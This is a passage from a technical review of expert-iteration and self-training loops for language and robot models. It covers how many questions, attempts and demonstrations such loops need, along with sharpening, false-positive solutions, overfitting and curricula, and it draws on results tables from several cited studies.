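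The guaranteed accuracy rises only where $F(x) > x$, which holds for starting accuracies inside an interval. The interval exists only if

$$\frac{a/\sqrt{n}}{c\,(1-\gamma-b/\sqrt{n})^{3/2}} < \frac{2}{3\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.385.$$

The limit comes from a change of variable. If $s$ is the left side and $y$ is the accuracy rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then $F(x) > x$ becomes $y(1-y)^2 > s^2$. The expression $y(1-y)^2$ is never larger than $4/27$, its value at $y = 1/3$, and the square root of $4/27$ is 0.385. As $n$ falls, $s$ grows and the two ends of the interval move towards each other until they meet. With the same constants as before:

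| Questions per round, $n$ | Left side (must be below 0.385) | Starting accuracies from which the guarantee rises |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.94 | none |
| 400 | 0.49 | none |
| 625 | 0.384 | 34% to 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 15% to 64% |
| 2,400 | 0.19 | 6% to 79% |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 2% to 91% |

The condition therefore needs about 625 questions per round. At 40 questions, the left side is five times the limit.

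### How far to trust the threshold

This condition is sufficient for a guarantee, but it doesn't prove that smaller loops fail. When it doesn't hold, the guaranteed accuracy stops rising, though the model's actual accuracy may still rise.

The constants are also only illustrative. With 2,400 questions and a starting accuracy of 27.5%, they guarantee an accuracy of at least 64% after one round, but a model that started under those conditions in the experiment described below reached only 28.7%. One likely reason for the gap is the choice of $\gamma = 0$ and $c = 0.5$, which requires every question to pass at least half as often as the average. Most real pools contain questions that the model almost never solves. If 40% of the questions fell below the required rate, the guarantee could not exceed 60%.

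The assumption of a finite set of candidate models is harder to justify. The required number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the set's size, so moderate changes in size have little effect. With the other constants unchanged, the condition requires about 250 questions for two candidates, 350 for ten, and 1,000 for a million. But fine-tuning adjusts weights that vary almost continuously, so the number of possible models is enormous. If 200 numbers, each with 1,000 possible values, were enough to describe everything fine-tuning could change, the condition would require roughly 75,000 questions.

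Liu and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that earlier theories of self-improvement also make it, that some successful systems search a finite archive of candidates, and that stronger language models need fewer independent directions of change during fine-tuning. The last point fits the earlier argument that a model with fewer plausible procedures to choose between needs fewer demonstrations. But none of these points gives a value for $|\Pi|$, so the theory cannot predict how many questions a particular model needs. It does explain why the benefit of extra examples shrinks slowly, and why a weak round can leave the next one with less to train on.

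### Experiments with fewer questions

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of $n$ with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Each run had three rounds, with new questions in every round and one attempt per question. Each count of accepted examples in the table is the number of questions multiplied by the starting accuracy.

| Questions per round | Accepted in round 1 | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Change (points) |
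|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | about 165 | 27.52% | 21.59% | 22.30% | 23.46% | −4.06 |
| 1,200 | about 330 | 27.52% | 26.76% | 27.32% | 28.08% | +0.56 |
| 1,800 | about 495 | 27.52% | 28.40% | 29.13% | 30.25% | +2.73 |
| 2,400 | about 660 | 27.52% | 28.66% | 29.75% | 30.67% | +3.15 |

More questions gave better results throughout. The test set has 1,319 problems, so a single accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The gain at 1,200 questions could easily be chance, and so could the difference between 1,800 and 2,400. The six-point drop in the first round at 600 questions is too large to dismiss as chance.

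However, a simple minimum number of accepted examples does not explain that drop. In the second and third rounds, the same run had only about 130 accepted examples per round, yet accuracy rose slightly each time. If 165 examples were too few to learn from, 130 should have hurt accuracy at least as much. The learning rate was the same for every $n$ and may have contributed to the drop by being too high for so little data.

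Each accepted example also contained unusually little information, only a question and a number, because the prompt told the model to give the final answer without showing its steps. Answering without steps also helps explain the low starting accuracy. In *Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3-8B, an older model, got 55.6% on problems of similar difficulty when it was allowed to write out its reasoning. A worked solution gives the model far more to learn from than a bare answer, so the GSM8K thresholds may be too high for loops that train on reasoning.

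Singh and colleagues found that a smaller pool could be enough. They ran a single round with their largest PaLM 2 model on different numbers of MATH problems, and 1,000 problems produced a significant gain. Accuracy was slightly lower with 4,000 problems than with 2,000. They suspected that random variation between training runs caused the drop, but repeating the experiment would have cost too much.

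Singh and colleagues kept up to ten solutions from 32 attempts at each problem, so their 1,000 problems correspond to many more accepted examples than 1,000 questions do in the GSM8K runs. In the full pool of 7,500, the model had correct solutions for about 5,000 problems. At the same rate, 1,000 problems would yield solutions to about 670, and at most 6,700 accepted examples, each with its reasoning written out. For the 5,000 problems, training on one self-generated solution to each gave better results than training on one human-written solution to each, and using several self-generated solutions per problem over three rounds was better still.

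Neither study went down to a few dozen problems. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, came closer. Their model, with 3 billion parameters, writes programs in Rust together with proofs that the programs meet a formal specification, and a tool called Verus checks the proofs. The model made ten attempts at each problem, and the developers kept at most one correct solution. Plain expert iteration gave these results, averaged over five runs:

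| Pool used for training | Accuracy on 78 MBPP problems | Accuracy on 85 HumanEval problems |
|---|---|---|
| The test problems themselves | 3.83% | 5.56% |
| 274 problems from another collection | 10.99% | 10.99% |

The model did better after training on 274 unrelated problems than after training on the test problems themselves. With ten attempts per problem, the models trained on the small pools solved about 18 of the 78 problems and 13 of the 85, so each round probably had fewer than two dozen accepted examples. On the larger pool, the corresponding figure was about 174. That pool was also easier for the model, so its size may not account for the whole difference. The closest available baseline, a method that puts 50 worked examples in the prompt, scored 6.5% and 7.2%. Its prompt differs from the one used in the loop, so these results don't show whether training on the small pools helped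 or harmed the model.

### More attempts and stricter checks

Developers who cannot find more questions can have the model make more attempts at the ones they have. In the theory, they keep only the first correct answer to each question, so extra attempts increase the number of different questions in the training set. The expected-yield formula implies that this helps most with hard questions, bringing their share of the accepted examples closer to their share of all the questions.

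Suppose attempts pass 50% of the time on half of 600 questions and 5% of the time on the other half. One attempt per question gives about 165 accepted examples and a factor $Z/\alpha_{\min}$ of 5.5. With 16 attempts per question, the number of accepted examples rises to about 468 and the factor falls to 1.4. Together, these changes make the error term in the one-round guarantee more than six times smaller.

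The measured benefit was smaller. With 2,400 GSM8K questions per round, Qwen3-8B gained 3.15 points over three rounds with one attempt per question, 3.99 with four and 5.34 with 16. Sixteen times as much sampling added 2.2 points. Liu and colleagues did not test extra attempts with the 600-question pool, where the extra sampling might have helped most.

A stricter verifier accepts fewer examples, which can hurt training when attempts are few. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model checks its own solutions with adjustable strictness. The paper reports that, with few attempts per problem, a strict check could leave too little data for training. But training on unfiltered programs made the model worse than it was at the start. With the best combination of attempts and checking, the model gained 4.2 and 6.7 points on two versions of a programming benchmark.

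### Stronger models and easier tasks

Liu and colleagues also kept the number of questions fixed and changed the model. They used 2,400 questions per round on GSM8K and 400 per round on an easier set from DeepMind Mathematics, a collection of generated school-level exercises. The easier set included addition, rounding and simple equations. The accepted counts below are again the number of questions multiplied by the starting accuracy.

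| Model | GSM8K: accepted in round 1 | GSM8K: accuracy before and after three rounds | Easier set: accepted in round 1 | Easier set: accuracy before and after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71 | 2.96% → 2.68% | 76 | 18.89% → 36.09% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 146 | 6.07% → 5.61% | 148 | 37.00% → 54.44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 249 | 10.39% → 13.62% | 224 | 55.89% → 70.42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 435 | 18.12% → 20.19% | 296 | 74.00% → 82.98% |
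| Qwen3-8B | 660 | 27.52% → 30.67% | 340 | 85.11% → 92.78% |
| Qwen3-32B | 926 | 38.59% → 43.77% | 392 | 97.89% → 96.69% |

The smallest model's results are the clearest evidence against any fixed minimum. It made no lasting progress on GSM8K with about 70 accepted examples in the first round, but its accuracy on the easier set rose from 18.9% to 35.2% in one round with about the same number. The illustrative constants would have given no guarantee at 400 questions. The examples from the easier set may have mainly shown the model how to answer in the required form and taught it little new arithmetic.

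For the same model, more accepted examples did not guarantee further progress. Its first-round gain should have raised the number of accepted examples from about 76 to 141 in the second round, but accuracy then rose by only 1.3 points and fell slightly in the third round.

At the other extreme, Qwen3-32B already solved almost all of the easier questions. It lost 2.2 points in the first round, despite about 392 accepted examples, and recovered only part of the loss. Its starting accuracy lies above the interval in which the theory's guarantee rises. Nearly all its accepted examples repeated what it could already do, so even slight damage from fine-tuning could outweigh the benefit.

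Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern on a synthetic task in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had to find the length of the shortest path through a graph. They used 5,000 questions per round and prepared question sets on which the model's initial accuracy ranged from 6% to 78%. Accuracy declined on the easiest sets. On the hardest sets, it became unstable, and the model sometimes stopped getting any questions right for one of the possible path lengths. But they had chosen the questions partly by whether the model initially got them right. Almost any change to the model would tend to lower its score on a set selected for its successes, so the selection may explain some of the decline.

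Singh and colleagues saw gains at every level of difficulty, including on problems the model already solved more than 75% of the time. The largest gains came on problems it initially solved between 25% and 75% of the time. This is consistent with an advantage for moderately difficult problems, but it doesn't suggest that training on easier ones is generally harmful.

*A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the length of the model's solutions. It divides the maximum number of tokens in an attempt by the average number the model needs to reach a correct solution. As this ratio approaches zero, correct attempts become so rare that the number of samples needed grows without bound. When the ratio is very large, the model learns reliably but gains little per round. In the paper's experiments,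 training was most efficient when the token limit was 1.5 to 2 times the average. The theory leaves out problems the model cannot solve at all.

An average acceptance rate can hide such problems. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) used expert iteration to train a 9-billion-parameter model to run experiments in simulated worlds and draw conclusions from them. On twelve kinds of task, the resulting model succeeded in 14.8% of tests, compared with 9.0% for a comparison model. The estimated gain was positive in all ten discovery worlds where the comparison model succeeded at least once. But on one kind of task, which required inferring a rule, the trained model passed three quarters of its entry-level attempts in the last training round and none at the levels used for testing. The entry-level successes increased the number of accepted examples but provided none at the harder levels.

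### The threshold for a curriculum

If easy questions provide most of the early accepted examples, developers might start with them and move on to harder ones as the model improves. Liu and colleagues compared such a curriculum with a loop that drew the same mixture of difficulties in every round. According to their theory, the curriculum is guaranteed to do better only above a critical number of questions. Just above that number, the range of starting accuracies for which the guarantee holds shrinks abruptly.

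The experiment compared a curriculum with a fixed mixture on the shortest-path task, using 15 starting points with initial accuracies between 35% and 55%. The questions became moderately harder from one level to the next. In most cases, the curriculum began to beat the fixed mixture at between 2,000 and 3,000 questions per round. That is how many questions the ordering needed to help, and a loop without a curriculum may improve with fewer.

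The number needed also depends on the task. On DeepMind Mathematics, Qwen3-8B benefited from a curriculum with only 1,000 questions per round. The best results often came from a partial curriculum, which kept some questions from every level in each round. When about 87% of each round's questions came from the scheduled level, the curriculum beat the fixed mixture by 17.1 points on sums with several terms and by 12.3 on problems mixing multiplication and division. On most other topics the best gain was below 4 points. A strict progression from easy to hard scored 6.6 points below the fixed mixture on finding the nearest whole number to a root.

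### Small rounds repeated many times

Wilf and colleagues found some evidence that a team with few questions can make up for small rounds by running more of them. They used a version of their loop that also generates new problems. Accuracy on their largest collection was 21.0% when they added 1,000 generated problems and trained once, and 42.3% when they added the same number over five rounds, 200 at a time.

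However, their loop keeps all earlier problems and attempts them again in every round, so the later rounds were not small. The additional rounds also involved more sampling, and the model could generate problems suited to its current ability. Generating more problems per round also helped. When Wilf and colleagues increased the number from 1,000 to 32,000, accuracy on the MBPP problems rose from 22.3% to 44.3%.

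If the number of accepted examples stays the same in every round, repetition has a limit. Yang, Feng and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a loop that trains on $n_0$ accepted examples in each round has at least a one-in-four chance of ending at least

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_0}}$$

below the best attainable average reward, regardless of the number of rounds. Here $C$ is a positive constant that depends on the problem. Each round estimates how to change the model from a limited sample, and that estimate contains random error. Later rounds can correct earlier errors, but they introduce new ones of about the same size. Unlike the guarantee from Liu and colleagues, this result does establish a limit on small loops. Without a value for $C$, though, the limit could be a fraction of a point or many points. It is ten times as large for 40 accepted examples as for 4,000.

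The remedy in their theory is to increase the number of accepted examples from round to round, so that the random error shrinks as the model approaches its best performance. They tested this with Llama-3-8B on mathematics problems generated from templates, and measured accuracy on held-out problems at two levels of difficulty:

| Accepted examples per round | Standard problems | Harder problems |
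|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 35.0% |
| 2,560 | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| 7,680 | 60.2% | 39.7% |
| 25,600 | 64.0% | 41.7% |
| 2,560 at first, then doubling each round | 65.7% | 47.3% |

The doubling schedule did best, but Yang, Feng and colleagues chose it from several they had tried, so the comparison somewhat favours it. Every schedule in the table used at least 2,560 accepted examples per round, far more than 40 problems would normally provide. A team with only 40 problems could follow a growing schedule only by collecting more and more solutions to the same problems.

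## What a model learns from a few dozen of its own outputs

Collecting more solutions to the same 40 problems helps less than one would expect from the number of solutions, because a model that writes its own training data mostly repeats what it can already do. A few dozen examples can still raise accuracy sharply in the first round, but later rounds add very little.

### One gain, then a stall

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *SEED*, adapted CodeGen-2B, a 2-billion-parameter programming model, to MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. They held back 100 problems for testing and ran four rounds of training:

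| Rounds completed | Programs in the training set | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.6% | 40.2% |
| 1 | 31 | 31.6% | 60.6% |
| 2 | 41 | 32.8% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 43 | 33.0% | 62.6% |
| 4 | 44 | 33.2% | 64.0% |

Training on 31 programs doubled pass@1. The next three rounds added 13 programs and raised pass@1 by 1.6 points, a gain that could be chance on a test of 100 problems.

This was not plain expert iteration, which would have trained on the programs that passed. Jiang and colleagues trained on repaired failures:

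1. The model writes five programs for each training problem. Among those that fail the tests, the developers keep the one to which the model gave the highest probability.
2. A second copy of the model, the reviser, makes 30 attempts to repair the failed program. Its prompt contains the problem, the failed program, the error messages, the failed tests and a correct reference solution.
3. The developers discard repairs that still fail or that copy the reference exactly. For each problem, they keep the repair with the smallest Levenshtein distance from the failed program.
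4. They fine-tune the latest model on the repairs from all rounds so far.

The 31 programs therefore depended on a lot of outside help. The reviser was trained on about 53 of the 176 training problems, using repairs written by people, and each of the remaining 123 or so came with a reference solution. A plain loop gets no such help on the problems it fails.

Even with this help, the reviser produced a valid repair for only about a quarter of the problems. The later rounds added ten, two and one new programs. Progress stalled when new examples were scarce, but the experiment does not separate the effect of this scarcity from that of overfitting.

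Part of the first gain probably came from learning what the exercises required. Putting four reference solutions in the prompt raised pass@1 to 24.4% without any training. Some of the model's failures were also close to correct. One program used Python's `reduce` function properly but did not import it. A few examples can plausibly correct a habit like that across many problems.

Jiang and colleagues got a higher pass@1 by fine-tuning on the repairs (32.8%) than on the reference solutions to the same problems (22.4%). A reviser that was prompted with examples instead of fine-tuned produced more repairs, covering 69% of the problems, but it often copied from the reference, and training on its repairs gave a pass@1 of only 26.2%. A model seems to learn efficiently from small corrections to its own work, but plain expert iteration provides no corrections because it keeps only attempts that were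 already right.

### Outputs the model already found likely

Let $\alpha(x)$ be the chance that an attempt at problem $x$ passes. If fine-tuning reproduced the accepted solutions' distribution perfectly, the new probability of each correct solution $z$ would be

$$p_{\text{new}}(z \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(z \mid x)}{\alpha(x)}.$$

Each correct solution becomes only 1.11 times as likely on a problem that the model solves 90% of the time, but 100 times as likely on one that it solves 1% of the time. All correct solutions to a problem gain by the same factor, so a method that was 50 times as common as another stays 50 times as common. The rarer method will probably not appear at all in a set of a few dozen examples.

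Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the term "sharpening" for training that concentrates a model's probability on the responses it already rates highly. They analyse a case with no outside verifier, in which the reward is the model's own log-probability:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model and $y$ is a complete response. This kind of training cannot create new information. It can still help, because computing the probability of a given response is easy for a model, but finding the most probable response may be very hard. Choosing the most likely token at each step does not always produce the most likely complete response. In the fine-tuning version of the method, developers sample $N$ responses to each prompt from the model and train it on the most probable one.

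Sharpening also depends on coverage. Let $C$ be the average over prompts of $1/\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)$, where $y^*(x)$ is the most probable response. In the worst case, any method that can only sample responses and look up their probabilities needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{C \log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2\,(1+\log(C/\epsilon))}$$

samples, where $\Pi$ is the set of candidate models and $\epsilon$ is the share of prompts on which the method may fail. For some simplified models, a version of XPO, the method that favours novel responses, can escape the dependence on $C$, but fine-tuning on the best of $N$ samples cannot.

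Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per prompt and trained on the most likely one. Accuracy for Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose by 19% on MATH and about 2% on GSM8K, relative to the original model's accuracy. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they come from the best checkpoint of each run. In separate tests without training, choosing the most likely response from a larger number of samples sometimes lowered accuracy. Some models were so weak at the task that their probabilities were a poor guide to correctness, and others gave the highest probability to short answers that skipped the reasoning.

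Expert iteration differs from this case because its verifier supplies information from outside the model. The verifier can reject likely answers that are wrong and accept unlikely ones that are right, so the loop is not strictly limited to sharpening. But Huang and colleagues found that, for the models and tasks they examined, correct responses tended to have higher probability than incorrect ones. Accepted examples will therefore tend to be responses the model was already likely to produce, even when an answer key selects them.

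Training with a verifier does not always lead a model to its best existing behaviour either. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on known mixtures of mathematics data so that they could trace each solution's format to its source. They then trained the models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a pass/fail reward. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in a second, more accurate format. PPO moved it almost entirely to the second format. When they doubled the amount of pretraining data in the first format, PPO moved the model to the first format instead, and final accuracy was lower.

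The training loop in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows sharpening over several rounds. Google's Gemma-2-2B model wrote ten solutions to each GSM8K training problem, and the researchers used an answer key to remove the wrong ones. In each round, they trained the latest model on 2,000 new solutions, with no more than one per problem.

| Rounds completed | Pass@1 | Pass@20 |
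|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.9% | 76.0% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 83.0% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 83.0% |
| 3 | 56.9% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 57.6% | 83.2% |

After the first round, the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve within 20 attempts, but it solved hardly any others. Training on 6,000 human-written solutions gave a pass@1 of 44.0% and a pass@20 of 85.6%, while training on 6,000 self-generated solutions gave 51.6% and 81.0%. The test had 500 questions, so the gap in pass@20 is suggestive at best. The test also required answers in an exact format, which may account for part of the gain in pass@1.

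These experiments demonstrate sharpening with thousands of examples. Sharpening may also limit loops that use only a few dozen, but this is an inference, and the MBPP results fit it only partly. Pass@10 on MBPP rose by 20 points in the first round, so training on the 31 repaired programs did more than make the model reliable on problems it could already solve.

### Few examples from hard problems

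The model learns the most from correct solutions to problems it rarely solves, but these are also the rarest examples. Suppose a pool has 20 problems that the model solves in 50% of attempts and 20 that it solves in 2%. Four attempts at each problem give about 40 correct solutions to the easy problems and one or two to the hard ones. In about one run out of five, the model solves none of the hard problems.

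A large pool will probably yield some hard examples, but it does not remove the bias. When Zelikman and colleagues ran their loop on GSM8K with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the accepted examples covered only 25% of the 7,473 training problems after 36 rounds.

The bias matters less if skills learned on easy problems carry over to harder ones. In the same researchers' addition experiments, the model usually did badly on sums of a given length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter. Zhao and colleagues found some transfer between benchmarks. After PPO training on GSM8K, one of their 1-billion-parameter models went from 33.4% to 43.6% on MATH-500, a harder set of competition problems. On recent AIME problems, which are harder still, single-attempt accuracy improved little or not at all. Easy examples may therefore be enough when the next level of difficulty needs only a small extension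 of the same method.

No experiment described so far isolates the effect of this bias. When Liu and colleagues made more attempts at each question, for example, both the number of accepted examples and their mix changed. An experiment could isolate the effect by training on equal numbers of accepted examples with different shares of hard problems.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Developers can obtain more solutions to hard problems by sampling more, but hard problems are also where false positives are most common. Suppose an attempt reasons correctly with probability $s$ and then always gets the right answer. If an attempt with bad reasoning still gets the right answer with probability $g$, the share of false positives among the accepted examples is

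$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s+(1-s)\,g}.$$

On a question with five options, blind guessing gives $g = 0.2$. If a model reasons correctly half the time, about 17% of its accepted examples are then false positives. If it reasons correctly only 5% of the time, 79% are. When bad reasoning reaches the right answer only 1% of the time, as might happen with numerical answers, these shares fall to 1% and 16%.

The expected share of false positives does not depend on the size of the set, but the actual share varies more in a small set. If 10% of accepted examples are false positives on average, about one in 18 sets of 15 examples will contain four or more. A set of 1,500 would almost never have such a high proportion. In a large set, the errors may also differ from one flawed solution to the next, while the sound solutions repeat the same valid steps. A few dozen examples give training less opportunity to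 separate the two. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments here do not test it.

Zelikman and colleagues ran into the problem when they tried to enlarge their training set. They normally sampled at a low temperature, which makes a model favor its most probable tokens. Raising the temperature to 0.5 or 0.7 made the attempts more varied, so more problems got a correct answer. But it also produced many more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were consistently worse. In arithmetic, where the model wrote out each column and carried digit, the written steps degenerated into nonsense and accuracy stopped improving.

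They give no accuracy figures for this comparison, and temperature affects more than the number of false positives. The result also does not hold for every model and task. Costello and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.8 and still saw gains in every round on GSM8K. Their models were newer and much better at the task, so a correct answer was more likely to come from sound reasoning.

The same researchers trained Gemma-2-2B on 2,000 unfiltered solutions. Its pass@1 was 45.1%, compared with 52.5% after training on 2,000 correct ones, and its pass@20 fell below that of the original model. Bad solutions therefore reduce the benefit of training, but most of the bad ones here presumably had wrong answers, which an answer key would have caught. The separate effect of false positives, especially in a small set, can only be inferred from these results.

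### Many passes over few texts

With few examples, developers must also decide how long to train on them. Jiang and colleagues used 32 programs for each update of the weights, so one pass through their first 31 programs was about one update. They made ten passes. Fewer passes might have changed the model very little, but each additional pass makes it easier for the model to memorize the programs.

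The training objective does not distinguish memorizing from learning a method. For $A$ accepted examples, fine-tuning minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A} \log p_\theta(z_i \mid x_i),$$

where $z_i$ is the accepted solution to problem $x_i$. If each problem has one accepted solution, the minimum is zero, and a model reaches it by giving each of those solutions a probability of 1. A model with billions of parameters can do this for 40 short texts without learning anything that helps on a forty-first problem.

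Memorization also spoils the next round's training data. When the model attempts the same problems again, it reproduces the solutions it has memorized, and the verifier accepts them. The acceptance rate rises, which looks like progress, but the new training set is almost a copy of the old one.

Loss of variety does similar damage on problems the model has not yet mastered. Suppose a model solves every problem in a pool 30% of the time. With 16 attempts at each, it will solve nearly all of them. Now suppose that after training it always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 has risen from 30% to 40%, but 16 attempts now solve only 40% of the pool, so the next round trains on correct solutions to fewer problems.

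Zelikman and colleagues saw a model overfit when its accepted examples covered few distinct problems. Their addition pool contained sums of one to five digits, but at first the model could solve almost none with two or more digits, so nearly all the accepted examples were one-digit sums, of which only 100 exist. When they started with 300 training steps, the model overfitted to one-digit addition. They usually used 40 steps in the first round and 20% more in each later round. They do not report how much the longer training reduced accuracy, but this suggests that shorter training can keep a loop going despite a narrow set of examples.

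Larger sets show milder effects. In the GSM8K loop with 2,000 examples per round, pass@20 levelled off but did not fall. Zhao and colleagues' *Echo Chamber* reports a PPO run in which pass@64 declined slightly towards the end of training while single-attempt accuracy improved. Neither experiment varied the number of passes over a few dozen texts, so the claim that training repeatedly on such a small set reduces the variety of a model's outputs is still an extrapolation.

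### Continuing from an overfitted model or starting again

If a round has overfitted the model, reinforcement learning can sometimes repair the damage. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) tests reinforcement learning from different checkpoints of a supervised fine-tuning run. Supervised fine-tuning had reduced the model's accuracy on out-of-distribution problems, which differ systematically from the training problems. Reinforcement learning restored part of the lost ability, but only when it started from checkpoints 420 to 1,200. It failed to restore the ability from later checkpoints. Even when recovery worked, the final model was barely better than the best checkpoint from fine-tuning alone.

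*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports more complete recovery. Reinforcement learning restored 99% of the lost generalization in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 85% in an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. Moderate overfitting therefore seems largely reversible, while heavy overfitting may not be. Both papers study ordinary supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, so they are only indirect evidence about a model that has overfitted to a few dozen of its own solutions.

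Restarting from the original model in every round keeps the damage out of later rounds, but it may slow the loop. Zhao and colleagues compared PPO with expert iteration that restarts this way. In each round of expert iteration, they sampled 64 solutions to every GSM8K training problem, about 480,000 in total, and removed duplicates from the correct ones. From the same 150-million-parameter starting model, PPO reached 60% on the GSM8K test, while three rounds of expert iteration stayed below 45%. Expert iteration also did worse in their other comparisons, even where the two methods trained on similar numbers of samples.

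Expert iteration also changed the format of the solutions much less than PPO did. Zhao and colleagues suspect that restarting from the original model slowed the change, and they suggest that it might help preserve variety. They did not test a version that continued from the latest model, so restarting remains only a possible cause. A shortage of examples cannot explain the difference, because the loop had thousands of problems and far more attempts than a small team would normally make. A loop that begins with a few dozen examples may therefore fall short of reinforcement learning even after its developers find more data.

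## Experiments with different numbers of demonstrations

A few dozen demonstrations were enough to start expert iteration in some experiments but not in others. In one robot experiment, a single demonstration per task worked almost as well as fifty. The outcome depended more on how often the model succeeded after learning from the demonstrations, and on how many problems it could then attempt, than on the number of demonstrations.

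### Addition from 50 worked sums

Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J to add numbers of one to five digits. They supplied ten worked sums for each length, so D was 50. Each worked sum shows the addition column by column from right to left, including each carried digit. The prompt for a problem contained the ten examples of its length. Every round used 10,000 problems from a pool of 50,000, spread evenly over the five lengths.

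Before training, GPT-J solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums with this prompt and almost none of the longer ones. After 16 rounds it solved 89.5% of all the sums. A model fine-tuned on 10,000 sums with answers but no working solved 76.3%.

Ten worked examples of two-digit addition gave GPT-J a way of writing out sums that worked on one-digit problems, but evidently did not teach it two-digit addition. Training on its correct one-digit solutions then helped it with two-digit sums. The large pool of problems made this possible. A round contained about 2,000 two-digit sums, so a success rate of 0.5% would yield about ten correct solutions. With only 40 two-digit sums, the same model would usually solve none.

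GPT-2 failed to bootstrap on the same task, and Zelikman and colleagues concluded from this that a model must do better than chance with the demonstrations in its prompt before the first round can succeed.

On CommonsenseQA (D = 10, N = 9,741), the loop raised GPT-J's accuracy from 36.6%, with the demonstrations in its prompt, to 68.8%. Fine-tuning GPT-J on the answers alone gave 60.0%. On GSM8K, the loop raised accuracy from 3.1%, with a short prompt of worked solutions, to 10.1%, and fine-tuning on answers alone gave 5.8%. With rationalization, which shows the model the correct answer when it fails, accuracy reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA and 10.7% on GSM8K. These figures slightly overstate the method's performance, because Zelikman and colleagues ran each loop until it stopped improving and reported the best result.

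It also mattered how the ten CommonsenseQA demonstrations were used. Keeping the same ten in the prompt during fine-tuning as well as sampling raised the accuracy of the loop without rationalization from 60.9% to 68.8%.

### One demonstration per task or fifty

Robot experiments allow cleaner comparisons because researchers can vary the number of demonstrations while keeping the tasks and training method the same. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the wine bottle on the rack", and outputs movements for a robot arm. A demonstration is a recording of movements that complete the task. Each starting arrangement of the objects counts as a problem, and a simulator that detects success serves as the verifier.

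The studies below train robots with reinforcement learning, most of them with a pass/fail reward. Reinforcement learning also learns from failures, so a starting policy that is good enough for these robots might still be too weak for expert iteration.

*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a pretrained model, OpenVLA-OFT, on four suites of ten tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. One version learned from a single demonstration of each task (ten per suite) and the other from 50 (500 per suite). Both then practised on 500 starting arrangements per suite.

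| Demonstrations per task | All four suites, before RL | All four suites, after RL | Longest tasks, before RL | Longest tasks, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | could not learn | 0% | could not learn |
| 1 | 48.9% | 96.9% | 17.3% | 91.7% |
| 50 | 91.0% | 99.1% | 86.5% | 98.5% |

Before reinforcement learning, the success rate was 42 points higher with 50 demonstrations per task than with one. Afterwards, the difference was 2.2 points overall and about seven on the longest tasks. The first demonstration made learning possible, and reinforcement learning provided most of the benefit of the other 49.

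Extra demonstrations could even reduce success on tasks they didn't cover. Li and colleagues trained the one-demonstration model further on nine of the ten tasks in a suite, either by imitating 450 more demonstrations or by reinforcement learning on 450 arrangements. Both methods exceeded 90% success on those nine tasks. On the tenth task, which this training left out, the model trained by imitation often fell to 0%, while reinforcement learning improved success in every case they tested. On one such task, success rose from 43.3% to 71.8%.

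The model also learned movements that were not in any demonstration. On a different benchmark, every demonstration of moving a can next to a pot showed the arm grasping the can, lifting it and putting it down. After reinforcement learning, the model pushed the can across the table instead. The demonstrations had given it one way to succeed, but the reward depended only on whether it succeeded, so it could switch to an easier method.

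*ExpertGen* (2026) trained robot policies on 50, 200, 500 or 1,000 imperfect demonstrations and then refined them by reinforcement learning in simulation. Results on four tasks, including lifting a banana and opening a drawer, hardly differed between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations. With 50, average success fell to 58.2%, even after reinforcement learning. The study tested nothing between 50 and 200, so more demonstrations could stop helping anywhere in that range. Its explanation is that reinforcement learning needs sufficiently varied demonstrations to refine, and 50 imperfect ones may all show much the same behaviour.

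The number of demonstrations can also understate how much outside help a robot receives. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), D is 1, but the method uses that demonstration repeatedly during training, as a basis for interventions in the robot's attempts. In experiments where the objects always start in the same place, the interventions stop permanently once the robot completes the task in an attempt with fewer than ten interventions.

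### Starting at zero or close to it

Li and colleagues report that reinforcement learning fails completely when the starting model never succeeds, and that gains are negligible when it succeeds less than 5% of the time. Later experiments support the claim that early successes matter, but not that there is a fixed threshold at 5%.

*SynthDemo-RL* (Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues, 2026) used altered versions of the LIBERO tasks, with objects in new places or a different goal. The starting model, a version of the pretrained $\pi_{0.5}$, had learned the original tasks from 50 human demonstrations per task. It failed all 50 test attempts on 27 of the 57 altered tasks.

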